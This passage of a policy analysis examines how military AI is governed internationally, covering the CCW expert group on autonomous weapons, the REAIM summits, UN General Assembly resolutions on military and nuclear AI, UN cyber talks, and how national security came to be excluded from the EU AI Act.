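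The change of verb matters less than the object that follows it. Diplomats have often used "elaborate" for writing treaties. In 2019 Russia itself led a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later. That committee knew it was writing a convention. The GGE has to write an instrument without knowing whether it will be law or what kinds of rule it should contain, so every disagreement about content can now become a disagreement about legal force.

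The new mandate goes further than the old one because it lets the group write a whole instrument instead of a list of its elements, which gives some support to the Swiss government's description of it as a step forward. The parties agreed on it without having adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so the lack of these was an obstacle only when a party chose to make it one. The Guardian reported, according to Bot Mutiny, that the CCW had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its parties did add a protocol in 2003 on clearing explosives left behind after a war, but they have not restricted the use of another type of weapon since the mid-1990s.

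### Can rules work without the main military powers?

Singapore gave the clearest defence of consensus at the September preparatory meeting. It said it shared the hope for binding rules, but that a treaty without the states most capable of building and using autonomous weapons would "hardly be considered effective". Japan and South Korea also stressed the need to keep the major states involved.

The argument for including the major military powers is strong for weapons that states fear meeting in battle, because a government is unlikely to give up a weapon that its likely enemy keeps. Several of Russia's neighbours left the landmine ban in 2025 for roughly that reason. In the CCW, the United States and Russia have accepted a common description of autonomous weapons and agreed that control and human judgment are needed to comply with the law, which a treaty among like-minded states could not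 have achieved. These points do not bind anyone, but they could influence how the two countries' armed forces design and test weapons even if no protocol follows.

However, a protocol adopted by consensus may not bind the major powers. A state that joins the CCW has to accept only two of its protocols. The United States joined in 1995 but did not accept the protocol on incendiary weapons until 2009. A government that dislikes a protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore let other states adopt it and decline to join. If it blocks negotiations instead, it prevents those states from making a rule that would not legally bind it.

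A state may try to prevent a protocol it could decline to join because the protocol would still give allies, courts and campaigners a standard for judging every army, including its own. India's statement in September suggests this concern, since it asked the group to avoid "stigmatization of emerging technologies". This weakens the claim that rules would have no effect unless the main military powers accepted them, since those powers would then have little reason to prevent them.

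Defenders of the CCW also assume that the states that matter are those taking part in its talks. The major arms producers matter a great deal, but so do the armies that buy from them, and some of those armies belong to states outside the CCW. The Philippines objected that the subject should not be "discussed mainly by the great military powers". A treaty open to all states could bind more buyers, limit transfers between its members and cover police forces. It could not restrain Russia's use of drones in Ukraine, which the CCW has not restrained either.

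Critics of consensus have to explain why another two years would be wasted, given that three years of work on the 2023 mandate produced an agreed text. Their best evidence is that states improved a common draft for most of those three years, and then in the last week a few delegations removed parts that many others considered essential. Nothing in the mandate for 2027 and 2028 prevents this from happening again. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said in a statement quoted by Løvold that consensus had led to "an empty agreement". That goes too far, since the group now has a task it did not have before, but the incentive to delay is the same.

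A majority could try to get around the deadlock without leaving the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes the procedure under Article 8 of the convention. Any party may propose a new protocol, and the Secretary-General must then ask all the parties for their views. If at least 65 of the 128 agree, he convenes a negotiating conference that every state may attend, including those outside the CCW. Panama suggested exploring this option in September, and the working paper from Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore included it as a possibility.

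Supporters appear to have enough votes to call a conference, because 70 parties had already said they were willing to negotiate on the GGE's text. But it is easier to sign a joint statement than to call a conference that Russia and the United States might boycott. Article 8 also requires states to adopt any new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could therefore attend the conference and claim a right to veto the protocol, and supporters would have to win the argument over whether adoption requires consensus.

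Governments could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Rauf told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to do this, depending on what the GGE achieves by 2028. A separate treaty could cover police use and include states outside the CCW from the start, but the countries whose armies campaigners most want to restrain probably wouldn't join at first.

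## Where is military AI that is not a weapon discussed?

The CCW's expert group, the GGE, deals with autonomous weapons, but much of the AI that armies use only informs or advises a person. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces used a program called the Maven Smart System to help identify targets during the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran between February and April 2026. Other programs recommend courses of action to commanders, sort intercepted messages or look for weak points in an enemy's computer networks. Governments discuss these uses in the First Committee, at summits outside the UN and in a new UN body on cyber security. None of these discussions has yet produced a binding rule on military AI.

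### What falls outside the GGE's subject

Software that proposes targets comes closest to falling within the GGE's mandate. Governments in the group have argued over whether an autonomous weapon must identify, select and engage a target, or only select and engage one. Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three criteria because they feared a looser description would include guided missiles. Software that passes its results to a person fits neither description because it never engages a target.

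Software that only advises can come close to deciding, however. Suppose a program sends an officer forty possible targets an hour, and the officer approves nearly all of them after a few seconds each. A human has formally made every decision, so the system is not an autonomous weapon, but the result may differ little from what the program would have done alone. The GGE has spent years on the meaning of human control, so it could discuss how much attention an approval requires, but it could not write rules for such software.

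Intelligence analysis is further from the GGE's mandate. A program that matches voices in intercepted calls attacks nobody, and its output may not reach a target list for weeks. Nuclear command is outside the mandate for a different reason. The CCW covers conventional weapons, so it would not cover even a fully automatic nuclear launch system. Cyber operations are less clear. A program that chooses networks and disables them without a human operator resembles an autonomous weapon, but it usually damages data or equipment, and the GGE's mandate concerns lethal systems. Governments have also discussed cyber security in separate UN groups for more than twenty years.

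Russia disputes that the GGE's subject is this narrow. In October 2025 Vorontsov, the deputy head of its First Committee delegation, called the group "the best forum for such a discussion" and said its work on military AI "is not limited to the issue of LAWS" but includes legal, technical and military questions (Vorontsov, 2025, *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*). This is partly right, because a sensible discussion of autonomous weapons has to include the software around them. But Russia also insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the group's description of these weapons. It reads the mandate broadly when another forum wants to discuss military AI, but narrowly when the GGE is deciding what its own text will cover.

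### Summits without a mandate

The Netherlands opened a different forum in February 2023, when it hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. REAIM has no treaty, no permanent membership and no power over the states that attend. The host invites governments, armed forces, companies and researchers, and governments may endorse a non-binding declaration at the end.

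| Summit | Document | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | Both endorsed it |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | The United States endorsed it; China did not |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 20 principles | Neither endorsed them |

Lee's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* reports that the Seoul meeting drew representatives of 96 nations and produced more practical guidelines than the first meeting. About 60 governments endorsed the guidelines. Digital Pakistan reported that the number fell to 35 of the 85 governments attending the later meeting in Spain, with Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine among those endorsing. The 20 principles ask for human responsibility over AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. Most professional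 armies would say they already do these things, so the burden of complying does not easily explain the refusals.

A non-binding declaration can still shape how armies write their manuals and what they ask of suppliers. REAIM has also produced a group of independent experts on military AI, which the UN lacks. HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026) describes this group, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, as a Dutch government initiative that began at the first summit. The commission published its recommendations in September 2025, and South Korea presented them that month at its Security Council debate.

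Russia, which the Dutch did not invite to The Hague, objects to the whole arrangement. Vorontsov complained that a few states work out standards "behind closed doors" and then ask everyone else to approve them, and he called the reports of such expert bodies biased. The charge of exclusion is accurate, and some governments that want strong limits on military AI make the same complaint.

### The First Committee takes up the subject

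The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two summits, brought the subject to the First Committee in 2024. The resulting Assembly resolution, 79/239, asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI in areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Its sponsors thus placed the new work just outside the GGE's mandate, which made it harder to accuse them of duplication.

In June 2025, UN Secretary-General Guterres published *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, which summarises submissions from governments and others on the benefits and dangers of military AI. Bruun and colleagues note that only 31 member states sent one, compared with 73 for a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Many governments apparently had no settled position on decision support, or too few specialists to write one.

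Those that did respond hoped for faster work, greater precision and better protection of civilians, with uses ranging from logistics to peacekeeping. They worried about shorter times for targeting decisions, the loss of human control, and miscalculation that could escalate a conflict. Many thought the risks were greatest where AI supports decisions to use force, and the list of eleven priorities for future talks includes systems that directly support combat. Beyond talks of this kind, Guterres recommended that states take steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on the whole subject.

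Resolution 80/58, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 and a factual summary for the First Committee. The UN secretariat put the extra cost at about $78,000. The Dutch representative had described the plan to the First Committee on 6 November as "a gradual step by step approach" with no fixed endpoint, according to the UN's automatically generated transcript, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Bruun and colleagues suggest that the sponsors chose Geneva because the talks on autonomous weapons had built up expertise there.

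Even this modest text drew separate votes on fourteen of its paragraphs. The committee kept all fourteen, none with more than four votes against. The Assembly then adopted the resolution by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

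Russia told the committee that the draft promoted an "exclusively Western approach", exaggerated the risks of AI and favoured the REAIM summits. It also saw no need for a meeting in Geneva, because states could hold the same exchange in the UN Disarmament Commission at no additional cost. The Commission is a better candidate than the GGE in one respect, since every UN member belongs to it, but it works by consensus and can only make recommendations. Vorontsov had also said that the Commission should stick to aspects of military AI that other forums do not discuss. If the GGE's work is as broad as he claimed, the Commission would have little left to discuss.

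India voted for the resolution but abstained on two paragraphs that mention international human rights law. It argued that armed conflict comes under international humanitarian law, and that applying human rights law "does not fall under the subject matter of this Committee" (India, 2025).

India's argument about the law is weaker than its argument about the committee. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the right to life continues to apply in war, although the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly argues that human rights law binds states in peace and war throughout the life of an AI system. The Assembly does assign human rights to its Third Committee and disarmament to its First, but the Assembly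 as a whole may discuss both. At least 144 states voted to keep each paragraph.

Limiting a forum on military AI to humanitarian law matters mostly off the battlefield. Human rights law governs how a state watches its own population and whom its police may detain, and armies feed data from this surveillance and policing into intelligence systems. A forum with that limit could say little about how a government collected the phone records that a targeting program later used.

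The United States, which had backed the 2024 resolution, rejected "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and opposed the human rights paragraphs. It said it would welcome talks with other nations outside the UN. Three months later, it declined to join the non-binding declaration at the summit in Spain, which was held outside the UN.

Mexico and Egypt voted in favour but criticised the text from the other direction. Mexico pointed out that UN members had never agreed on what "responsible" use means, and objected to treating talks among like-minded countries as inclusive. It also regretted the resistance to clear wording on human control. Egypt wanted more emphasis on risks and less on opportunities. The word "responsible" came to the Assembly from the summits, so this is a small example of the second stage of regime shifting that Helfer describes. But the states that brought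 it to the UN were wealthy hosts of the summits, and they did so over the objections of some developing countries.

### Three days in Geneva

The exchange took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Small Wars Journal (2026) explained beforehand that "informal" at the UN usually means there is no broadcast, and that in this case no product was required except the summary. It noted the irony that this would still be the most formal UN process on governing military AI so far.

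UNODA's agenda, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), divided the three days into thirteen sessions. One of the first questions was "What is the 'military domain'?" Ten months earlier, the Assembly had barred its scientific panel from that domain without defining it. Three sessions covered AI systems from early design through testing, use and sale to withdrawal from service. The session on use covered both decision support and the use of force, including what supervision or override a commander needs when an AI system contributes to a strategic decision. Another session covered AI combined with cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear technology.

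This was a broader subject than the GGE has ever had, and the speakers were a more varied group than diplomats usually hear, including a researcher from the Russian Foreign Ministry's academy, a scholar from Tsinghua University in Beijing, a Microsoft director and a legal adviser from the ICRC. Russia attended despite its vote, but the United States did not attend.

According to Klare, many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgment and raise the risk of unintended escalation and civilian deaths. NDTV reported that India's ambassador said responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines". That phrase comes from a principle the GGE agreed on for autonomous weapons in 2019, so India was applying a rule from the narrower forum in the wider one without asking the GGE to extend its mandate.

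Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and the participants reached no consensus on any measure. They largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, proposed that states use the following months to consider next steps for the Assembly's autumn session.

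Participants in the final working session discussed which forum should take the subject forward and how to avoid duplicating the work of others. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests that the exchange could grow into a single forum on military AI and related issues, but expects the great powers' reluctance and the number of existing initiatives to make this difficult. Resolution 80/58 provided for only one meeting, so a second would need a new decision by the Assembly.

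In the summer of 2026, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) created a more permanent body, the Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, with money from Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. In October the institute announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and others, as well as voluntary guidelines for industry and a project on armed groups. The institute's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). UNIDIR can bring people together and publish research, but it cannot adopt rules or speak for states.

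The guidelines could still matter for decision support, because companies make many of the important choices before an army buys the software. They decide how high a program's confidence score must be before it shows a target, and whether the screen displays the evidence for that target. Diplomats in the GGE rarely discuss these details.

### Who controls the nuclear warning screen

The Assembly addressed AI in nuclear command in a separate resolution, 80/23, which it adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mexico was among the countries behind it, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The Assembly demanded that states keep "human control and oversight" over the systems that command, control and communicate with nuclear weapons, including any that use AI, until those weapons are eliminated.

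The main strength of that demand is its breadth. Most public promises on the subject concern the decision to launch, but a leader can make that decision personally and still rely on false information. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the fear that corrupted data could distort nuclear decision-making and lead to a hasty launch. If a warning system wrongly reports incoming missiles, a president may have only minutes to question the warning. Geiss said in October 2026 that AI is entering early warning and reconnaissance, and that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

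Six of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted against the resolution: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic joined them. The other three nuclear states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it. Klare connects the American vote to the Trump administration's rejection of international control over AI.

That does not explain the votes of Britain and France, which had supported the general resolution on military AI. The principle of human control was probably not the obstacle either, since in 2022 Britain, France and the United States had jointly promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. They probably disliked the Assembly, where states without nuclear weapons have a large majority, making demands about how they run their arsenals. The reference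 to eliminating those arsenals probably added to their objections. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it would find any duty concerning their command systems awkward to accept.

The vote totals support this explanation. At the same meeting, 119 states voted for a resolution backing the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, compared with 118 for human control and 167 for the text on military AI in general. Many governments seem to have treated resolution 80/23 as a question about nuclear weapons first and AI second, although the totals don't show whether the same countries supported both nuclear texts. The sponsors might have won more support for a shorter text that left out disarmament, but they would have had to ask countries that want to abolish nuclear weapons to settle for managing them more safely.

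Like the Assembly's other recommendations, this demand is not legally binding. A binding rule would need a treaty or direct agreement among the nuclear-armed states. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva includes all nine of them, but it works by consensus and has produced no treaty since the 1990s. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covered only their two countries and the final decision, not the warning systems that inform it. Four of the five governments that paid for UNIDIR's new centre voted against the resolution, so they are evidently more willing to fund research on the problem than to accept the Assembly's direction on it.

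### Is AI part of the UN's cyber talks?

The First Committee's cyber decision in 2025 was much easier. On 6 November, less than half an hour before it voted on military AI, the committee agreed without a vote to support a new permanent body, the Global Mechanism. The body's full name refers to developments in information and communications technology in the context of international security, and to responsible state behaviour in its use. The mechanism replaced a working group that had held eleven sessions since 2021 and adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025.

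The Global Mechanism meets in New York for a week each year, with smaller thematic groups in between and a review conference every five years from 2030. Its five-part mandate covers threats, voluntary norms of behaviour, international law, confidence-building between states, and help for countries with weaker defences. According to Vorontsov, states decide both procedure and substance by consensus. Companies and campaign groups can take part only if no government objects.

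AI is within this remit when a state uses it in or against computer systems. The Mechanism's subject is the technology and how states use it, so a government may raise an attack that an AI model planned, or the theft of a model from a company's servers. The earlier working group's reports also listed AI among the technologies that could make cyberattacks faster and better aimed. The Mechanism has no general mandate on AI, however, so an airstrike is not within its remit just because a targeting program was used.

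Governments that agreed to create the Mechanism disagree about what it should produce. Vorontsov wanted it to consider legally binding agreements on cyber security, but in the same speech he opposed further restrictions on weapons that use AI. An AI program built to attack power stations could count as either a cyber security issue or a weapon, and Russia's position would depend on which. Iran also wants binding cyber rules. The United States insisted that the Mechanism must not add exorbitant costs and that the UN has no operational role in training countries beyond supporting voluntary schemes. The consensus rule makes binding cyber rules unlikely.

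The hardest cases involve all of these subjects. If one state's hackers used AI to insert false data into another's nuclear early-warning system, the Global Mechanism could discuss the intrusion, and the First Committee could discuss whether people had kept control of the system that accepted the data. The June exchange had a session on such combinations, and one of its guiding questions was how civilian AI models might affect cyber security. The CCW's expert group, Russia's preferred forum for military AI, would need a new mandate to discuss either the hacking or the nuclear warning system.

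## How did national security come to be excluded from the EU AI Act?

Unlike the UN forums that discuss military AI, the EU can legally bind companies and police forces in 27 countries. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets conditions on many others. Article 2(3) excludes military, defence and national security uses from the Act.

In April 2021, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an Act that excluded only military AI. National governments added an exclusion for national security seven months later, and the European Parliament resisted it until the last days of negotiations in December 2023. The governments' main argument was that national security is outside the EU's mandate because its treaties leave the matter to member states. The Act's drafts and the case law of the EU's Court of Justice only partly support that argument.

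### Five versions of one clause

National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council of the European Union (the EU Council), and a different government chairs the work every six months. The European Parliament must then agree to the same text.

| Version | What falls outside the Act | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" | Starting point |
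| EU Council draft, November 2021 | Systems developed or used "exclusively for military or national security purposes" | Removes systems that only intelligence services use |
| EU Council general approach, December 2022 | Any system, so far as its supply or use serves "activities concerning military, defence or national security" | Also removes intelligence services' use of ordinary commercial or police systems |
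| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Same as the Commission proposal | Restores everything except purely military systems |
| Adopted text, June 2024 | Supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Removes intelligence use again, but keeps suppliers within the Act if they also sell for other purposes |

No version of the Act covered purely military AI. The Commission left it out, Parliament did not try to include it, and the dispute was always about national security. The lack of dispute over military AI resembles the non-decisions that Bachrach and Baratz described, although members of Parliament may have thought that the treaties settled the matter.

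The Commission's original exclusion covered only systems that were exclusively military. A recital (an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles of an EU law) tied the exclusion to the Common Foreign and Security Policy, a field in which the treaties do not allow the EU to pass legislation.

Eighteen governments sent written comments that autumn, most of which appear in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021). The Czech Republic called the military exclusion "too restrictive", because it can be difficult to establish that a system has only military uses. It wanted the exclusion to also cover systems used "predominantly for safeguarding of national security or defence". Finland asked how the Act would treat AI for national security, and Slovakia wanted negotiators to examine the division of powers between the EU and its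 members. Poland apparently wanted to narrow the exclusion, so that it would end once a system affected civilians.

Slovenia, which held the Council presidency, produced the first compromise text on 29 November 2021. In the accompanying note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the presidency described the reference to national security as a clarification. This implied that national security had been outside the Act all along, although the Commission's text did not mention it. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, disagreed, warning in *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights* of "increasing loopholes" that would enable AI-based surveillance.

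A year later, under the Czech presidency, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) dropped the word "exclusively" from Article 2(3), so the exclusion now depended on what a system was being used for. The 2021 draft would have covered an intelligence service's use of an ordinary face recognition program, because police forces and shops bought the same program, but the 2022 text excluded that use. It also excluded results that a system outside the EU produced for national security use inside it. Ambassadors unanimously approved the text as the general approach, the governments' agreed negotiating position, on 18 November 2022, and ministers did the same on 6 December.

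Some of what the ambassadors said is public because journalists obtained the minutes. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), published by the newsroom Investigate Europe, draws on more than 100 documents from these closed meetings. On 18 November the French representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden supported the French position.

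The word "maintained" is accurate because the national security exclusion had been in the EU Council's text for a year by then. France clearly led the defence of the exclusion, but the written record suggests that the Czech Republic is more likely to have proposed it, though France may also have pressed for it privately in 2021. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the exclusion to the wishes of "a number of Member States". The votes were unanimous, so no government thought the exclusion was worth blocking the Act over, though some may have accepted it only as part of a larger compromise.

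### Does the treaty require the exclusion?

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU to respect its members' essential state functions and states that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments argued that the EU therefore had no power to regulate how they use AI to protect national security.

Recital 24 of the adopted Act repeats this argument in wording taken almost entirely from the EU Council's 2022 text. It also gives a more practical reason, the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security work. For military AI, the recital adds that public international law is the more appropriate legal framework. But public international law has no binding rules written for military AI, so it cannot yet do what the Act does for civilian AI.

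The treaty argument is strongest for what an intelligence service does with its own staff and equipment. If the Act applied, a national regulator could ask to inspect the service's software, and the Commission could take the government to court over how the service used it. Governments have good grounds to say they never gave the EU that role.

The argument is weaker for the software as a product. The Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and a face recognition program is a product whether a shop or an intelligence service buys it. The EU has also passed laws much closer to defence. A 2009 directive regulates how governments buy arms and sensitive security equipment. In April 2021, the same month as the AI Act proposal, the EU adopted rules for its defence research fund that generally deny money to projects on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human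 control. Both laws are limited, since governments can bypass the directive to protect essential security interests, and the fund's conditions bind only those who apply for money. Still, they show that Article 4(2) does not put every law touching on defence beyond the EU's powers.

### Two judgments from October 2020

On 6 October 2020, six months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the Court of Justice considered the same treaty article when it decided two sets of cases on phone and internet records. In the first, the campaign group Privacy International had challenged the British intelligence agencies' bulk collection of data from communications companies. In the second, La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and others had challenged French and Belgian laws that made companies keep data about their customers' communications.

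Several governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because the measures protected national security and the relevant directive excluded state security. The Court accepted that each state defines its own essential security interests and chooses how to protect them. But it held that a national measure's security purpose "cannot render EU law inapplicable" or release a government from complying with it. The directive excluded the activities of the state itself, but these measures imposed duties on private companies, and the directive did regulate how those companies handled data.

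The Court then ruled out the general and indiscriminate transfer of data to intelligence agencies. It allowed governments to order indiscriminate retention only when they faced a serious and genuine threat to national security that was present or foreseeable. Such an order had to be limited in time and open to review by a court or an independent body. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* concludes from this case law that governments must meet certain conditions when they invoke national security.

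Opponents of the AI Act's exclusion rely heavily on these judgments. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exclusion contradicts them. She said that under the Court's rulings, companies that take part in national security work remain subject to EU law, the national security exception must be interpreted very narrowly, and governments must justify relying on it.

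The judgments undermine the claim that the treaty required such a broad exclusion. If EU privacy law can bind a company that acts for an intelligence agency, EU product law could do the same. However, the Court accepted that when a state intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on companies, national law governs most of what it does. This supports the governments' view of their own services' operations.

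The judgments are less useful for challenging Article 2(3) now that it is law. The Court was interpreting a directive whose scope the EU had already chosen, and it did not require later laws to have the same scope. The AI Act's exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, which removes the distinction between state and company that decided the 2020 cases. To overturn the exclusion, the Court would have to find that it breaches a higher rule, such as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. But the Charter binds governments only when they implement EU law, so excluding an activity from the Act can also make the Charter harder to invoke.

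France had a particular reason to want wording that left less room for such rulings. After the 2020 judgment, its government asked the country's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to disregard it, arguing that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. The Conseil d'État refused on 21 April 2021, the day the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act.

### What Parliament gained and lost

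Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The position did not exclude national security and would have banned far more police uses of AI than the Commission had proposed. Negotiators for Parliament, the EU Council and the Commission then met in closed sessions known as trilogues. They discussed the scope of the Act at the third session, in early October, but could not agree.

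On 17 October Spain, which then held the presidency, sent the other governments a note that treated prohibitions, law enforcement and national security as a single subject for negotiation. The note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), offered two softer versions of the security exclusion. Under the first, the Act would be "without prejudice" to governments' powers over defence and national security, "in line with EU law". The second would keep the full exclusion for defence but use more flexible wording for national security, such as that of the Data Act, a law on sharing data. It could also mention the Court's case law in the recitals.

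The first option was a savings clause, like those Raustiala and Victor found in treaties on plant genes. It would have protected governments' powers without declaring that the Act never applied, so a court could have decided case by case whether a government was really exercising those powers. The presidency described this wording as "closer to the Treaty" than the EU Council's own position. Officials wrote the note to set out early ideas before the political negotiations, so it did not commit the other governments. But it is hard to argue that Article 4(2) required the exclusion when the government chairing the talks thought a milder clause was closer to it.

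The final session began on 6 December 2023 and lasted about a day and a half. An official who was present told Maggiore and colleagues that negotiators worked through the night and reached the prohibitions only at six in the morning, when everyone was exhausted.

The final security exclusion combines the two approaches. Its first paragraph is a savings clause saying that the AI Act does not affect national powers over national security. The wording closely resembles the Data Act's. The second paragraph contains the EU Council's exclusion, with the word "exclusively" restored. Parliament had wanted neither provision. Recital 24 does not mention the Court's case law.

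| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition in public places | Ban without exceptions | Ban on police use, except to find certain victims, stop serious threats or find suspects in 16 kinds of crime, with prior authorisation |
| Emotion recognition | Ban at work, in education, in policing and at borders | Ban at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions |
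| Predicting who will commit crimes | Ban on assessing the risk from individuals or groups | Ban on predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building face databases by indiscriminately copying images online or from security cameras | Ban | Ban |
| National security | No exclusion | Exclusion |

A Parliament source called national security one of the toughest battles and said "we lost it". The official at the final session described the result more favourably, pointing to the requirement for authorisation by an independent national authority. Both accounts are consistent with the table. Parliament got roughly the compromise Spain had suggested in October on policing, but less than Spain had suggested on national security. The published documents do not show whether anyone explicitly traded one for the other, but the presidency had grouped the two issues,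 so negotiators must have known that a concession on one could affect the other.

Governments also made arguments about the needs of the police and industry, which did not depend on Article 4(2) or anything else in the treaties. In November 2023 the French delegation warned that without wider permission to use these technologies, companies might move to places "where fundamental rights did not play a role". Another French document from that month said it was very important to be able to search for people by signs of their religion or political opinions if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk.

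### One face recognition system, three users

In February 2025, the European Commission set out its interpretation of Article 2(3) in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). It interprets the exclusion as depending on why someone supplies or uses a system, regardless of whether the user is a public body or a private company. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

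Suppose a large railway station installs cameras and a program that compares every passing face with a watch list as people walk by.

The police would break the Act if they used the program to look for a pickpocket, because pickpocketing is not among the 16 kinds of crime that justify live face recognition. They could use it to find someone suspected of planning a bombing, but they would need a national law that permits such searches, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. They would also have to register the system and notify regulators of each use.

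If an intelligence service uses the same cameras and software to gather intelligence for national security, none of those AI Act conditions apply, even if the supplier designed the software for the police and the service has not changed it. The service must still obey national law and the European Convention on Human Rights, so travellers' protection depends largely on the country they are in.

A company that sells the program for both police work and national security must meet the Act's requirements for suppliers, because it does not supply the program exclusively for an excluded purpose. If it also operates the cameras, the Act covers the searches it runs for the police but not those it runs for the intelligence service, even if the same employees run both. The company could avoid the supplier requirements for a separate version made solely for intelligence services. If the program is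 built on a general-purpose model, that model's developer would still have to meet any requirements the Act sets for such models.

If a government ordered the contractor to scan travellers and hand over the results, the Court's reasoning in the 2020 judgments suggests that EU data protection law would apply to the contractor's part of the work, even though the AI Act would not. A judge could then examine whether the order was necessary and proportionate, but data protection law does not impose the Act's specific duties on testing, logging and human oversight.

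The hardest situation is when the intelligence service tells the police that the program has recognised a suspect. If the police start using the intelligence service's system themselves, recital 24 and the guidelines make clear that the Act applies from then on. It is less clear what follows if the police receive only a name and the time the person passed a camera. They would be acting on the output of a system they had not used, and might not know how often it makes mistakes.

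According to the guidelines, Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, cannot rely on the exclusion. This is consistent with Article 4(2), which reserves national security to the member states. Frontex would therefore have to follow the Act at a border where a national service using similar software for national security might not have to.

### Who decides what counts as national security?

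The Act does not define national security. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission's guidelines use the definition from *La Quadrature du Net*. In that case the Court described national security as a state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society, which includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. In other judgments the Court held that road safety and the organisation of the courts are not matters of national security.

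The definition rules out the most far-fetched uses of the exclusion. A government could not easily claim that a program for catching speeding drivers protected national security. But the definition does not separate police work on terrorism from intelligence work on it, and the Act itself treats terrorism as a reason for police to use live face recognition. The guidelines say that the Act covers systems the police use to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, including when they are protecting the public from threats. A police force could still describe a search for a bomber as national security work, because the exclusion depends on the purpose of the search and not on who carries it out. Some domestic intelligence services, such as France's DGSI, also carry out criminal investigations.

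The Commission quoted the Privacy International judgment in the guidelines, but the judgment fits the AI Act imperfectly. In that 2020 case, governments wanted to use national security to escape a law that otherwise applied to the companies involved, whereas under Article 2(3) EU law itself provides the exclusion. The judgment is more useful for showing that calling a use national security is not enough to exclude it. A court can still ask whether the real purpose meets the EU definition and whether the use was exclusively for that purpose. This supports eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary for lawyers, which says the Commission wants the exclusions interpreted narrowly.

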